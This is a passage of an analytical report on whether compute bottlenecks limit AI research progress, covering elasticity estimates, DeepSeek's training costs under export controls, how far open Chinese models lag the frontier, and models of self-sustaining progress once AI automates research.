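| Different calculation of compute prices | 27 | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Relative prices predicted from local wages | 27 | 2.77 | 0.13 |

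Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar in every case, but in one case, where they calculated compute prices differently, σ for raw compute fell to 0.89, which makes researchers and compute weak complements. That estimate has a standard error of 0.10, so it is also compatible with a σ of 1. The estimate for 2020 onwards has a standard error of 0.67, so it doesn't establish that σ is above 1.

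### Was research compute always a third of training compute?

The companies did not publish how much compute they used for research. Whitfill and Wu estimated it from a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, applying that ratio to all four companies in every year. They call research compute the coarsest of their variables.

The ratio looks wrong even for OpenAI in 2024. By Denain and Wu's figures, OpenAI spent more than nine times as much on compute for the rest of its research and development as on final training runs. Cunningham and colleagues report similar proportions for the OLMo 3 family of open models. The news report's ratio differs so much from Denain and Wu's mainly because its training figure included a lot of compute that did not go into final runs.

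The estimates of research compute are also far too small. This method implies that OpenAI used about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for research in 2023 and 2024. At 4.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, that would have cost about $29 million, whereas the news report put research compute at $1 billion for 2024.

An error of the same proportion in every year would not affect the estimate of σ, because the constant in the regression would absorb it. But if the ratio of research compute to training compute changed over time, the estimate would be wrong. Suppose relative prices changed tenfold and compute per employee appeared to rise 380-fold, which implies a σ of 2.58. If the ratio fell from 10 to 1 over that period, the true rise would be 38-fold and σ would be 1.58. If the ratio rose tenfold, σ would be 3.58.

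The near-frontier estimate depends even more on the assumption that research compute is always a third of training compute. Under that assumption, the number of near-frontier experiments never changes, and Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the estimate could be "badly wrong". The assumption also puts training compute on both sides of the equation. Once it cancels out, the regression estimates only how headcount moved with relative prices at a given level of training compute. A σ near zero then means headcount hardly responded to prices, which could have many causes, including how fast a young company can recruit.

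The raw-compute estimate also leaves out better algorithms, which let a company run more experiments of a given quality on the same chips. The price of an experiment therefore fell faster than the price of a FLOP. Correcting for this moves the estimate of σ towards 1 but can't take it below 1. If algorithmic efficiency rose as fast as the ratio of wages to compute prices, the corrected σ would be about 1.8.

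Both versions also treat all employees as equally skilled and assume that companies can buy as much of either input as they want at the going price. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings "inconclusive". With data this weak, the two estimates are better evidence that the result depends on how the compute input is defined than that either value of σ is correct.

### The argument from manufacturing

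Before this estimate existed, Epoch AI argued that research could not speed up much without more compute. It relied on Oberfield and Raval's estimate of about 0.7 for σ between capital and labour in US manufacturing. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) gives their range as 0.5 to 0.7 and notes that it applies to traditional capital rather than AI. If σ were that low in AI research, unlimited research labour could raise research input only two- to sixfold with equal weights. Epoch AI concluded that any acceleration without more compute would end before efficiency had improved tenfold.

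Tom Davidson replied in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), objecting, among other things, that the manufacturing data cover too small a range. The ratio of labour to capital varies by about a factor of two in a typical study, but the argument depends on predictions for changes of many orders of magnitude. Such studies also tend to measure effects within a year or so. Estimates of σ are higher over longer periods, possibly because companies find new ways of working that suit the inputs they have.

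Davidson also points out that a factory study counts workers but provides little evidence about the effect of smarter or faster ones. He cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much progress would speed up if every researcher at a company were as good as its best. The median answer was sixfold. The sample is very small, but better judgement plausibly reduces the need for compute in AI research more than it reduces the need for equipment in a factory. AI researchers routinely test ideas on small models, whereas a manufacturer can't learn much from a washing machine a thousandth of the normal size.

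Researchers with few chips could run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones early, or work on things that need little compute, such as the software that lets a model use tools. Davidson argues that the production function treats research as only as strong as its weakest link, even though a developer may need only one of these routes to succeed. But the routes may not be equally good, since tool use can make an existing model more useful without helping researchers learn how to train a better one.

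Davidson's last main argument concerns how much unlimited labour could speed up AI progress. Economic studies put σ between about 0.45 and 0.87, which implies a maximum speed-up of between 2 and 100 times. Davidson finds a maximum below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible, so he thinks σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1. This relies on his own judgement, and that of researchers he spoke to, about the question in dispute. His range also allows for a bottleneck, since at σ = 0.83 a 1,000-fold increase in labour raises research input only about tenfold.

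### Does past growth in compute rule out a low σ?

One critic of Epoch AI's argument estimated that compute for AI experiments had grown by about eight orders of magnitude since AlexNet, while the number of frontier researchers had grown by three or four. If researchers and compute were strong complements, the number of researchers should have become the bottleneck long ago.

A low σ fits AI companies' spending badly. Suppose that in 2012 compute and researchers had equal weight in the production function and σ was 0.71. After such growth, a 1% increase in compute would raise research input by only 0.01% to 0.025%. A company minimising its costs would then spend just 1% to 2.5% of its research budget on compute, but AI companies spend far more on compute than on people. A low σ could fit today's spending only if researchers had been almost irrelevant in 2012 and compute had been nearly the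 only constraint.

Defenders of a low σ can avoid this result by counting near-frontier experiments instead of FLOP. The number of experiments a developer can run at that scale has not grown by anywhere near eight orders of magnitude, because the largest training runs have grown so much. A developer then has to spend more on compute every year just to run the same number of experiments, which would explain why its compute budget keeps rising.

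Davidson replies that near-frontier experiments have become scarcer, because the largest training runs have grown much faster over the past decade than the world's supply of AI compute, yet algorithmic progress does not seem to have slowed. This is evidence against a strict bottleneck, but it is weaker than it looks, because a single company could still have run plenty of near-frontier experiments by spending more. For example, a company that spends $100 million on a training run instead of $1 million can also spend $50 million on 500 experiments at a thousandth of the larger run's scale. The number of researchers also grew over the same decade, which may have made up for a fall in experiments.

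The constant-elasticity function describes only how inputs combine at one moment, and leaves out how today's discoveries make tomorrow's experiments cheaper. A model discussed online adds this effect while holding the stock of chips constant. In the notation of the law of idea production, it can be written

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × (A^k × E)^m × L^λ

Here m is how strongly progress depends on experiments, and k is the extent to which better algorithms let the same chips run more useful experiments. With E and L constant, algorithmic efficiency keeps growing at the same percentage rate if φ + k × m equals 1, and its growth slows if the sum is smaller. For example, if φ and m are both 0.5 and every doubling of efficiency also doubles the number of useful experiments (k = 1), progress keeps its pace without new chips or staff. If efficiency gains add no useful experiments (k = 0), progress slows.

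The value of k depends on how the developer uses its gains. If it trains more and more capable models and its experiments have to keep up with them, better algorithms reduce the compute needed for the experiments and the final run in the same proportion. The number of near-frontier experiments stays the same, so k is 0. If the developer only wants to reach a fixed capability with less compute, its experiments can shrink along with the model, and k may be close to 1. A company trying to match last year's best model can therefore make more progress with a fixed stock of chips than one trying to surpass this year's.

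Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, call the evidence on compute bottlenecks mixed, and think the answer depends on whether experiments need proportionally more compute as frontier runs grow. Scaling laws already let researchers extrapolate from very small models, which suggests that experiments may not need to grow in proportion. But small tests can miss most of the gain from scale-dependent innovations such as the Transformer, which suggests that they may. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) also allows that experimental compute could be a strong complement to research labour, but leaves a full account of compute's role to future research.

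### What AI researchers expect

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports March 2024 interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies about what would happen if labour suddenly became abundant. The interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 digital copies replaced each employee at their company, each as skilled as the original but thinking 30 times as fast, a 900-fold increase in labour. The copies would run on extra chips, while compute for experiments and training would keep growing at its usual rate.

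Most of the five named the time that experiments take to run as the main bottleneck, and one said that experiments were already queuing for chips. Their estimates of the effect on progress still differed widely:

| Researcher | How much faster AI progress would be | Gain from experiments without bugs | Gain from using smaller experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 3 times | 30% | 5% |
| 2 | 3.3 times | 1.5 to 2 times | More than from removing bugs |
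| 3 | 20 times | 2 to 5 times | 10 times |
| 4 | 2.5 to 10 times | 2 to 5 times | "Massively speeds things up" |
| 5 | 3 to 10 times | 5% | 15% to 20% |

The last two columns refer only to the experimental part of a project. Much of the disagreement is about how far small experiments can replace large ones. Researchers spend most of a small experiment writing the code, so more labour would speed these up a lot. But one of the five warned that some methods work only at scale. Training a model on human feedback, for instance, might not improve GPT-2 even though it works with GPT-3 and GPT-4.

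They also disagreed about whether researchers could choose experiments better. Some thought competent researchers already choose about as well as the noise in the results allows. Another thought a few experiments produce most of the value, and that researchers would find more of them if labour were abundant. One researcher thought fine-tuning, which adapts a trained model to a particular task, was short of people more than chips.

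Forethought summarises the estimates as a speedup of 2 to 20 times. With equal weights and no duplicated work, a 900-fold increase in labour would produce that speedup if σ were between 0.5 and 0.93, so the researchers seem to expect some complementarity. But duplicated work would have a similar effect. With σ = 1 and λ = 0.5, progress would be 5.5 times as fast, well within the estimated range. The interviewers also found the five researchers through their own professional networks, and all five answered before reasoning models existed.

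Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. The survey would be inexpensive to run, but doubling is too small a change to be informative. With equal weights on researchers and compute, twice the researchers would raise research input by 38% if the elasticity of substitution (σ) were 0.71 and by 47% if it were 2.58, and few managers could tell the difference. Asking about ten times the researchers would work better, because research input would then be 2.4 times as large in the first case and 4.6 times as large in the second.

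A better test would give randomly chosen teams different amounts of labour and compute. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that this would be expensive and suggest replacing some of the human labour with AI systems to reduce the cost. The experiment should also vary the size of the models the teams are trying to improve. Otherwise it could not show whether the compute needed for experiments grows with the size of the final training run.

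### If the growth of compute slows

If research depends heavily on experiments, a slowdown in compute would hold back algorithms as well as training runs. Whitfill and colleagues model an extreme case, in which experimental compute is the only input to algorithmic progress and the number of researchers makes no difference. They measure capability by the time horizon, the length of task that an AI system can complete, and combine three relationships:

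1. The time horizon depends on effective compute, A × C.
2. Algorithms improve according to the law of idea production, with E in place of research labour. After a while, A therefore grows r times as fast as E on a log scale.
3. Training compute and experimental compute grow at the same rate, because each takes a fixed share of the total.

If the time horizon rises as a fixed power of effective compute, its growth rate is proportional to that of compute. If compute grows half as fast on a log scale, so does the time horizon.

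If compute grows fivefold a year and r is 0.95, a value they cite for OpenAI, algorithms improve 4.6-fold a year and effective compute grows 23-fold. If compute growth halves on a log scale, to 2.2-fold a year, algorithmic improvement in the model slows to 2.1-fold and effective compute grows 4.8-fold. A forecaster who assumed algorithmic progress didn't depend on compute would still expect algorithms to improve 4.6-fold and effective compute to grow about tenfold.

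Adding researchers only slightly reduces the effect of slower compute growth. Whitfill and colleagues also tried a version of their model with σ = 1 and a weight of 0.67 on labour, in which OpenAI's staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year. Halving compute growth then cuts time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. More researchers can keep algorithms improving, but they can't replace the lost training compute, and staff numbers were already growing much more slowly than compute.

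Models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families offer a test of the assumed power law between compute and time horizons, since the models in each family share nearly the same methods. A single slope for all the models and tests explained 91% of the remaining variation in time horizons, or 95% after a correction for models trained on too much or too little data for their size. The gains seemed to level off somewhat for the largest models. The comparison supports the assumed power law, but doesn't test whether experimental compute drives algorithmic progress.

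They then applied the model to OpenAI's projection of its spending, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. An AI system that completes month-long tasks half of the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. One that completes them 80% of the time would arrive seven years later than the past trend suggests. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them falls in the years of slow growth. If the returns to compute also diminish, as they may be doing for the largest models, even a system that completes week-long tasks half of the time would arrive seven years late instead of two.

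The forecast assumes that time horizons doubled steadily, about every seven months, from 2019 to 2025. Chan and colleagues report that time horizons have doubled about every three months since 2024. For compute alone to explain this in the model, its growth would have had to more than double on a log scale, from fivefold a year to over 25-fold. Estimated growth in training compute and in the total stock of chips is far below that. Either each increase in compute now adds more to the time horizon than it used to, or something the model leaves out, such as better research labour, has sped up algorithmic progress. If research labour is responsible, a slowdown in compute growth would cause shorter delays than the model predicts.

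## What have developers with less compute achieved?

US export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips to China, are the closest thing to a randomized experiment on how the number of chips an AI company has affects its models. In October 2022 the US government stopped Nvidia from selling its A100 and H100 chips in China. Nvidia then sold China the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips, until the government banned that too in October 2023. Chinese developers have had to compete with less compute than the leading US companies, so their results give some idea of how much hardware better methods can replace.

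The comparison is very imperfect because Chinese companies kept the chips they bought before each ban, and some may have obtained others illegally. They could also learn from newly released US models. DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, is the best-documented case because it publishes many of its methods and some of its costs.

### What DeepSeek's $6 million covered

DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), it performed about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two leading closed models (models whose developers keep the parameters private). DeepSeek pre-trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens in less than two months, using 2,048 H800 chips. Several techniques kept the cost down:

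- V3 is a mixture of experts. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, so pre-training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using every parameter each time would have taken 18 times as much.
- If too many tokens go to the same experts, the chips that hold the others sit idle. After each training step, DeepSeek's software slightly lowers the selection scores of overloaded experts and raises those of underloaded ones. The usual remedy, an extra penalty during training, can make the model worse.
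- Much of the arithmetic uses 8-bit numbers, which are quicker to process and take up less memory than the usual 16-bit ones.
- A schedule named DualPipe lets chips calculate while they exchange data, which hides most of the communication delay.

The mixture of experts reduces the number of operations needed for training. The 8-bit arithmetic and DualPipe let each chip perform more operations per hour.

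| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

This total is the source of the often-quoted $6 million. It prices the chips as if DeepSeek had rented them only for the final training run. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* states that the total excludes earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. The total also excludes staff costs. If final runs took the same share of research and development compute at DeepSeek as Denain and Wu found at OpenAI (9.6%) or MiniMax (22.6%), the whole compute bill would have been between $25 million and $58 million.

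DeepSeek's stock of chips may have been worth far more than that. *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (Amodei, 2025) cites reports that DeepSeek had 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, a generation that includes the H100 and H800, and puts their cost at about $1 billion. Amodei cautions that the reports may be wrong. If DeepSeek did have 50,000 chips, they could have supplied all the hours in the table in less than two and a half days.

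In January 2025 DeepSeek followed V3 with R1, a reasoning model built on the same base. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a fairly simple kind of reinforcement learning. The model writes 16 answers to a question whose correct answer is known, and the software compares each answer's reward with the average for the group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 answers in a group are right, each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes answers like the right ones more likely. Comparing answers within a group saves compute because it avoids training a second model to predict rewards, as the usual method does. During this training, an early version, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on a mathematics competition.

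R1 cost $294,000 to train, on top of the $6 million for V3, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. It trained for 80 hours on 512 H800 chips, according to a Reuters story on CTV News. At $2 per chip-hour, that would cost about $82,000, so the $294,000 probably includes other runs, such as the one for R1-Zero. DeepSeek also acknowledged for the first time that it owned A100 chips and had used them to prepare experiments with a smaller model. US officials told Reuters that DeepSeek had obtained "large volumes" of H100s after the US export ban, while Nvidia said that the company had used lawfully acquired H800s.

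### Was DeepSeek ahead of the trend?

One interpretation is that the export controls forced DeepSeek to become so efficient that better methods outweighed better hardware. V3's design gives this some support. For example, DualPipe is most useful to a developer whose chips have slow connections.

Amodei argues that V3's low cost was roughly to be expected by then. His company, Anthropic, had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet 9 to 12 months earlier for a few tens of millions of dollars. At the fourfold yearly improvement he assumes, an equally good model should have been three to four times cheaper by late 2024. He also judges V3 to have been worse than the leading US models, as if trained with half the compute, so a model on the trend would have cost about an eighth as much as those models. V3 matches that trend if Sonnet cost about $45 million, but falls slightly short if Sonnet cost $30 million,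 which would make V3 5.4 times cheaper.

The conclusion depends heavily on the factor of two for V3's lower quality. Without it, the expected saving is only three- to fourfold, which means V3 beat the trend. Amodei says Sonnet was much better at real-world coding, but V3 scores 133 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), compared with 129 for the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, though the uncertainty ranges overlap. Amodei also runs a competitor of DeepSeek and wrote the essay to defend export controls.

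DeepSeek-V3 can also be compared with GPT-4, which doesn't require knowing Anthropic's private costs. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released 21 months before V3, took 6.4 times as much training compute. Over that time, algorithms that improve threefold a year would cut the compute needed by a factor of 7, and algorithms that improve fourfold a year would cut it by a factor of 12. V3 also scored seven points higher than GPT-4, so the full efficiency gain was larger than 6.4-fold. V3 may have been on the trend or somewhat ahead of it, but it doesn't stand out as a break from the trend.

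The techniques DeepSeek described may not be the main reason for its efficiency either. Epoch AI points out that if efficiency grew tenfold a year, it would have risen a million-fold in the almost six years between GPT-2 and V3, yet the two models' algorithms do not look different enough to explain that. Better data may account for much of the gain.

Amodei also disputes that scarcity drove the innovation, estimating that the major US companies had only two to three times as many chips as DeepSeek's reported 50,000. He expected the gap to grow as the controls blocked sales of newer chips. He thought R1 appeared at an unusually favourable time, because companies were spending so little on reinforcement learning that raising the budget from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains. Several companies could match OpenAI's o1 at that price, but he expected this to end once the leaders spent hundreds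 of millions or billions.

### Chinese models in 2026

More than a year later, Chinese developers were still close behind. Epoch AI's estimates show how little training compute some of them used:

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 133 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 147 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150 |
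| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 |

Kimi K2.5 came within two ECI points of GPT-5 less than six months later, with about an eleventh of the compute. DeepSeek gained 13 points between V3 and V3.2 with only 27% more compute, improving nearly as fast as the frontier as a whole. Much of that gain probably came from training in reasoning and from longer answers, which cost more to produce. The ECI scores are uncertain by several points, and Epoch AI labels the compute figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative.

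DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in April 2026. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the larger version, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters, uses 49 billion of them per token and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. That implies about 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, three times as much as V3. DeepSeek's training compute therefore grew about 2.3-fold a year over the 16 months between the two releases, less than half the fivefold annual growth at the frontier. The smaller V4-Flash used about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than V3.2, but its base model beat V3.2's on most of DeepSeek's own tests.

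V4's main savings are in handling long texts. It merges the entries that a Transformer stores for earlier tokens, so that each merged entry covers several tokens. Some layers use only the most relevant merged entries, while others merge the entries more heavily and use all of them. With a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% of V3.2's computation per new token and a tenth of its memory for stored entries.

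These savings let DeepSeek charge low prices. Fortune (2026) put V4-Pro's price at $3.48 per million output tokens, compared with $30 at OpenAI and $25 at Anthropic. But DeepSeek acknowledged that a shortage of high-end compute limited V4-Pro's capacity at launch, according to Gizchina. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek Drops Cheaper V4 AI as Huawei Jumps In* reports the company's warning that the limits could last until the second half of the year, when the Chinese manufacturer Huawei expected to ship large systems built from its Ascend 950 chips. DeepSeek planned to cut prices as Huawei's production grew.

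A shortage of chips can hurt a developer even after it has trained a competitive model. Export controls are probably only part of the cause, since Fortune reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had also raised prices and limited usage to manage demand. Other Chinese developers also raised prices and withdrew unlimited subscriptions. It is harder to judge how much the controls held back V4's training, because DeepSeek has not disclosed which chips it used.

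### How far behind are they?

DeepSeek estimates from reasoning tests that V4-Pro trails the best models by three to six months. Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI measured the lag for open-weight models in general, the best of which now mostly come from China. For each day from January to late May 2026, they took the open model with the highest ECI score and found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The lag averaged four months, or six if the open model had to score higher outright. Their earlier study found an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025, so the gap had not closed.

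The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models can carry out cyberattacks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) compares open models with earlier closed ones on 70 short tasks and on longer simulated attacks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai did about as well as the best models released four months before it, and V4-Pro matched one released five months before it. In 2025 AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months.

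Both models did worse on the longer attacks. One simulation has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. In it, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. V4-Pro did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months before V4-Pro and was not among the best models at cyberattacks even then. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has fewer long simulations than short tasks. At advertised prices, however, a full attempt with V4-Pro cost only about $1.19, compared with $85 for Opus 4.5.

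Public tests probably make the lag look shorter than it is. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers optimize more for the public ones. One comparison discussed online found that the gap was almost twice as large on private tests, although some of the difference may come from outside companies running the open models badly. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. Leading companies also keep some of their strongest models private, which hides part of their lead.

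But open models have become much more useful. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) claims that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, but that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that earned Anthropic its revenue.

These lags all measure how long ago the leaders reached the follower's present level, which may differ from how long the follower will need to reach the leaders' present level. For example, according to the blogger yaroslavvb's tracker in *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index in June 2026, matching a model from 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model already scored 60. AISI likewise warns that its results do not predict whether open models will soon repeat the large jumps in cyber ability that two closed models made in April 2026.

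### Does a short lag mean equal skill?

Suppose a follower trails the leader by four months and uses a tenth of the training compute of the leader's current model. If the leader's effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, its current model has 2.5 times the effective compute of its model from four months ago. The follower matches that older model, so it has 2.5 times less effective compute than the leader but ten times less actual compute, and its methods appear to be four times as efficient. With a six-month lag, they would appear 2.6 times as efficient.

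Copying alone cannot explain this. A follower that copied all the leader's methods would be equally efficient but would still have only a tenth of the compute. Copying does, however, let a follower run fewer experiments. DeepSeek knew from o1 that reasoning training worked before it released R1, and Amodei regards R1 as essentially a replication of o1.

Distillation can make a follower look more efficient than the leader, because estimates of the follower's training compute leave out the compute used to train the teacher model. Sometimes the teacher and student belong to the same company. DeepSeek used an R1 model to improve V3's reasoning, and for V4 it trained separate specialist models in fields such as mathematics and coding, then used them to teach a single model. Followers can also train on answers from a rival's model, as Anthropic says MiniMax did with Claude. Amodei took no position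 on reports that DeepSeek had done the same with Western models.

Training aimed at public tests would have a similar effect, and so would overestimating the leader's compute. Whatever is left after correcting for these effects would be evidence of better methods, but nobody has published the data needed to make the corrections.

A company with less compute would show its skill more clearly by doing something first. DeepSeek reports that V4-Pro beats Gemini 3.1 Pro, a leading Google model, on academic tests with a million tokens of text. If independent tests confirm this, it would suggest that DeepSeek has moved ahead in at least one area, handling long texts, which is also where it has worked hardest to save compute. Cheng, in *How do industry professionals in China view DeepSeek V4's strengths and limits?*, judges V4 powerful as engineering optimisation.

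### Who gains more from better methods?

Pilz and colleagues argue that greater efficiency helps both followers and leaders. Suppose a capability needs 2 × 10²² FLOP with existing methods, and one developer has 10²² FLOP while another has 10²³. Only the larger developer can reach it. A method that is three times as efficient raises their effective compute to 3 × 10²² and 3 × 10²³ FLOP. The smaller developer can now reach the capability, and the larger one can do something neither could do before. Existing capabilities therefore spread to developers with less compute, but the biggest spenders still tend to discover new ones first.

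Amodei makes the same argument about DeepSeek. US companies can adopt its methods and use them in training runs that cost billions. He thinks greater efficiency will not lead them to spend less, because a more capable model is worth so much to them.

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues instead that diminishing returns will bring "meek" models, those trained or run with limited resources, close to the performance of the best ones. The refitted Chinchilla formula can illustrate this. Suppose two developers start with 10²² FLOP of training compute and use the same methods, which improve threefold a year. The leader's compute grows fivefold a year. The follower's budget stays fixed, so its compute grows only 1.49-fold a year, as chips improve.

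| Years | Leader's compute advantage | Leader's loss above the floor | Follower's loss above the floor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 0.320 | 0.320 | 0 |
| 2 | 11-fold | 0.122 | 0.188 | 0.066 |
| 4 | 127-fold | 0.046 | 0.110 | 0.064 |
| 8 | 16,000-fold | 0.007 | 0.038 | 0.031 |
| 12 | 2 million-fold | 0.001 | 0.013 | 0.012 |

The gap is widest after about three years and then shrinks, even though the leader's advantage in compute keeps growing. The later rows extend the formula far beyond the data behind it, and no company could sustain that spending for 12 years. Those rows only illustrate how much a floor on loss helps the follower.

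The follower's customers may or may not notice the remaining gap, depending on how loss relates to capability. A small difference can matter a great deal in long tasks. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 200-step task 13% of the time, but at 99.5% it succeeds 37% of the time. The larger lags that AISI found in long attacks fit this pattern. The leader may also find something new to scale, as OpenAI did with reasoning, and again get larger gains from extra compute.

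The measured lags do not yet show convergence. The gap narrowed on AISI's cyber tasks but grew slightly on the ECI. Neither result directly tests the argument, because Chinese developers have also been increasing their training compute.

### Large budgets without a lead

OpenAI's GPT-5 slightly outscored xAI's Grok 4 with what was probably far less training compute, which suggests that compute alone doesn't determine which model is best. xAI may have used its compute less efficiently, or the estimate for Grok 4 may be wrong. If it is ten times too high, the two models took similar amounts. The extra compute may also have helped xAI catch up quickly rather than take the lead, since Grok 4 matched the score of OpenAI's o3 within three months of o3's release, although xAI was a much younger company.

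Meta, by contrast, was one of the world's largest buyers of AI chips when it released two Llama 4 models in April 2025, but neither took the lead. Meta reported that both models had 17 billion active parameters and that one was trained on 22 trillion tokens and the other on 40 trillion. That implies only 2 to 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute, about as much as DeepSeek-V3 used. Meta had also announced a far larger model, Behemoth, but did not release it at the time. So a company can own a huge number of chips while using little of their capacity to train the models it releases.

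Meta may have kept the models small so that they would be cheap to run for its enormous number of users. It also released them without a reasoning version, three months after R1. A third possible explanation is that Meta lacked the right researchers, and the pay offers that Sam Altman described two months later suggest that Meta thought so. In April 2026, its new model, Muse Spark, scored 155 on the ECI, within three points of the best model then available. That recovery is consistent with an earlier shortage of talent, but Meta had also spent another year buying chips, so it is unclear which made the difference.

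## What changes when AI systems do the research?

Companies such as Meta have had to buy chips and hire researchers separately. If an AI system can do a researcher's job, a developer can use some of its chips to run AI researchers and the rest to test their ideas. Better algorithms then help developers find further improvements, because the same chips can run more AI researchers, or more capable ones.

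People often call this feedback *recursive self-improvement*, but they mean different things by it. A 2026 note from METR lists uses that range from any feedback, to feedback strong enough for faster-than-exponential growth, to AI that improves itself without human help. The most important question for a developer is whether the feedback can keep progress accelerating without more chips or staff.

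### Compute as research labour

Research labour becomes much more plentiful if chips can supply it. Forethought argues that soon after AI fully automates AI research, companies could run orders of magnitude more AI researchers than there are leading human researchers. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that in August 2026, Anthropic already had around 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering work at any given time on its most-used internal platform. These agents work under human direction or supervision, so they are not yet equivalent to 30,000 researchers.

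AI systems that do research use chips that could otherwise run experiments, train models or serve customers. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, and ten of them mentioned this trade-off. One guessed that $100,000 of compute might do work that would cost $1 million in researchers' salaries. At that rate, a company would rather use its best model for its own research than sell access to it. But ten also said that companies need revenue and investors, so they can't keep a good model to themselves.

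The production function from the discussion of substitution shows how a company should divide its chips between running experiments and running AI researchers. With equal weights and an elasticity of substitution of 1, research input is the square root of the product of experimental compute and labour. A company with 100 chips gets the most research input by using 50 for each. A split of 90 to 10 in either direction gives 40% less.

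Buying chips also becomes more effective. When people did all the research, doubling experimental compute without hiring anyone raised research input by only 41% in this example. If chips also supply the labour, doubling them doubles both labour and experimental compute, and therefore research input, however well one can substitute for the other. Substitution still matters if the company has a fixed stock of chips and relies on better algorithms, because those algorithms let it run more AI researchers but may not let it run more near-frontier experiments.

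### When progress sustains itself

The law of idea production, dA/dt = θ × A^φ × L^λ, treats research labour, L, as something a company hires. Suppose instead that AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, and that doubling algorithmic efficiency, A, doubles the number of AI researchers those chips can run. L is then proportional to A, so

dA/dt = constant × A^(φ+λ)

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency:

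g_A = constant × A^(φ+λ−1)

If φ + λ is above 1, this rate rises as algorithms improve. If the sum is below 1, the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than the AI workforce, and progress slows. Since r is λ / (1 − φ), r is above 1 exactly when φ + λ is. With human researchers, an r above 1 meant only that algorithms improved faster than research effort grew, but when AI systems do the research, it means that progress speeds up without new people or chips.

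The table shows how long it takes A to double again and again if the first doubling takes six months.

| φ + λ | Second doubling (months) | Fifth | Tenth | All ten together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6.9 | 10.4 | 20.9 | 121 |
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 60 |
| 1.2 | 5.2 | 3.4 | 1.7 | 35 |

In the last row, each doubling takes 13% less time than the one before. The times add up to only 46 months however many doublings there are, so A becomes infinite in the model in less than four years. Cunningham and colleagues use the term *intelligence explosion* only for AI capabilities that reach infinity in finite time. No real system could reach infinity, and the exponents would have to change before then.

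Cunningham and colleagues also derive a more general condition, which allows better algorithms to affect research in several ways. They start from the elasticity of one quantity with respect to another, which is the percentage by which the first changes when the second rises by 1%. The calculation has three steps:

1. Find every path by which better algorithms affect the speed of further improvement, dA/dt.
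2. Multiply the elasticities along each path.
3. Add up the results for all the paths.

Progress keeps accelerating on its own if the total is above 1. The threshold is 1 because the growth rate of A is dA/dt divided by A. If A rises by 1% and dA/dt rises by more than 1%, the growth rate goes up.

In their baseline model there are two paths. Past discoveries directly make new ones easier or harder to find, which is the effect that φ measures. Better algorithms also make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds improvements faster. The condition is therefore

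φ + (elasticity of capability to A) × (elasticity of dA/dt to capability) > 1

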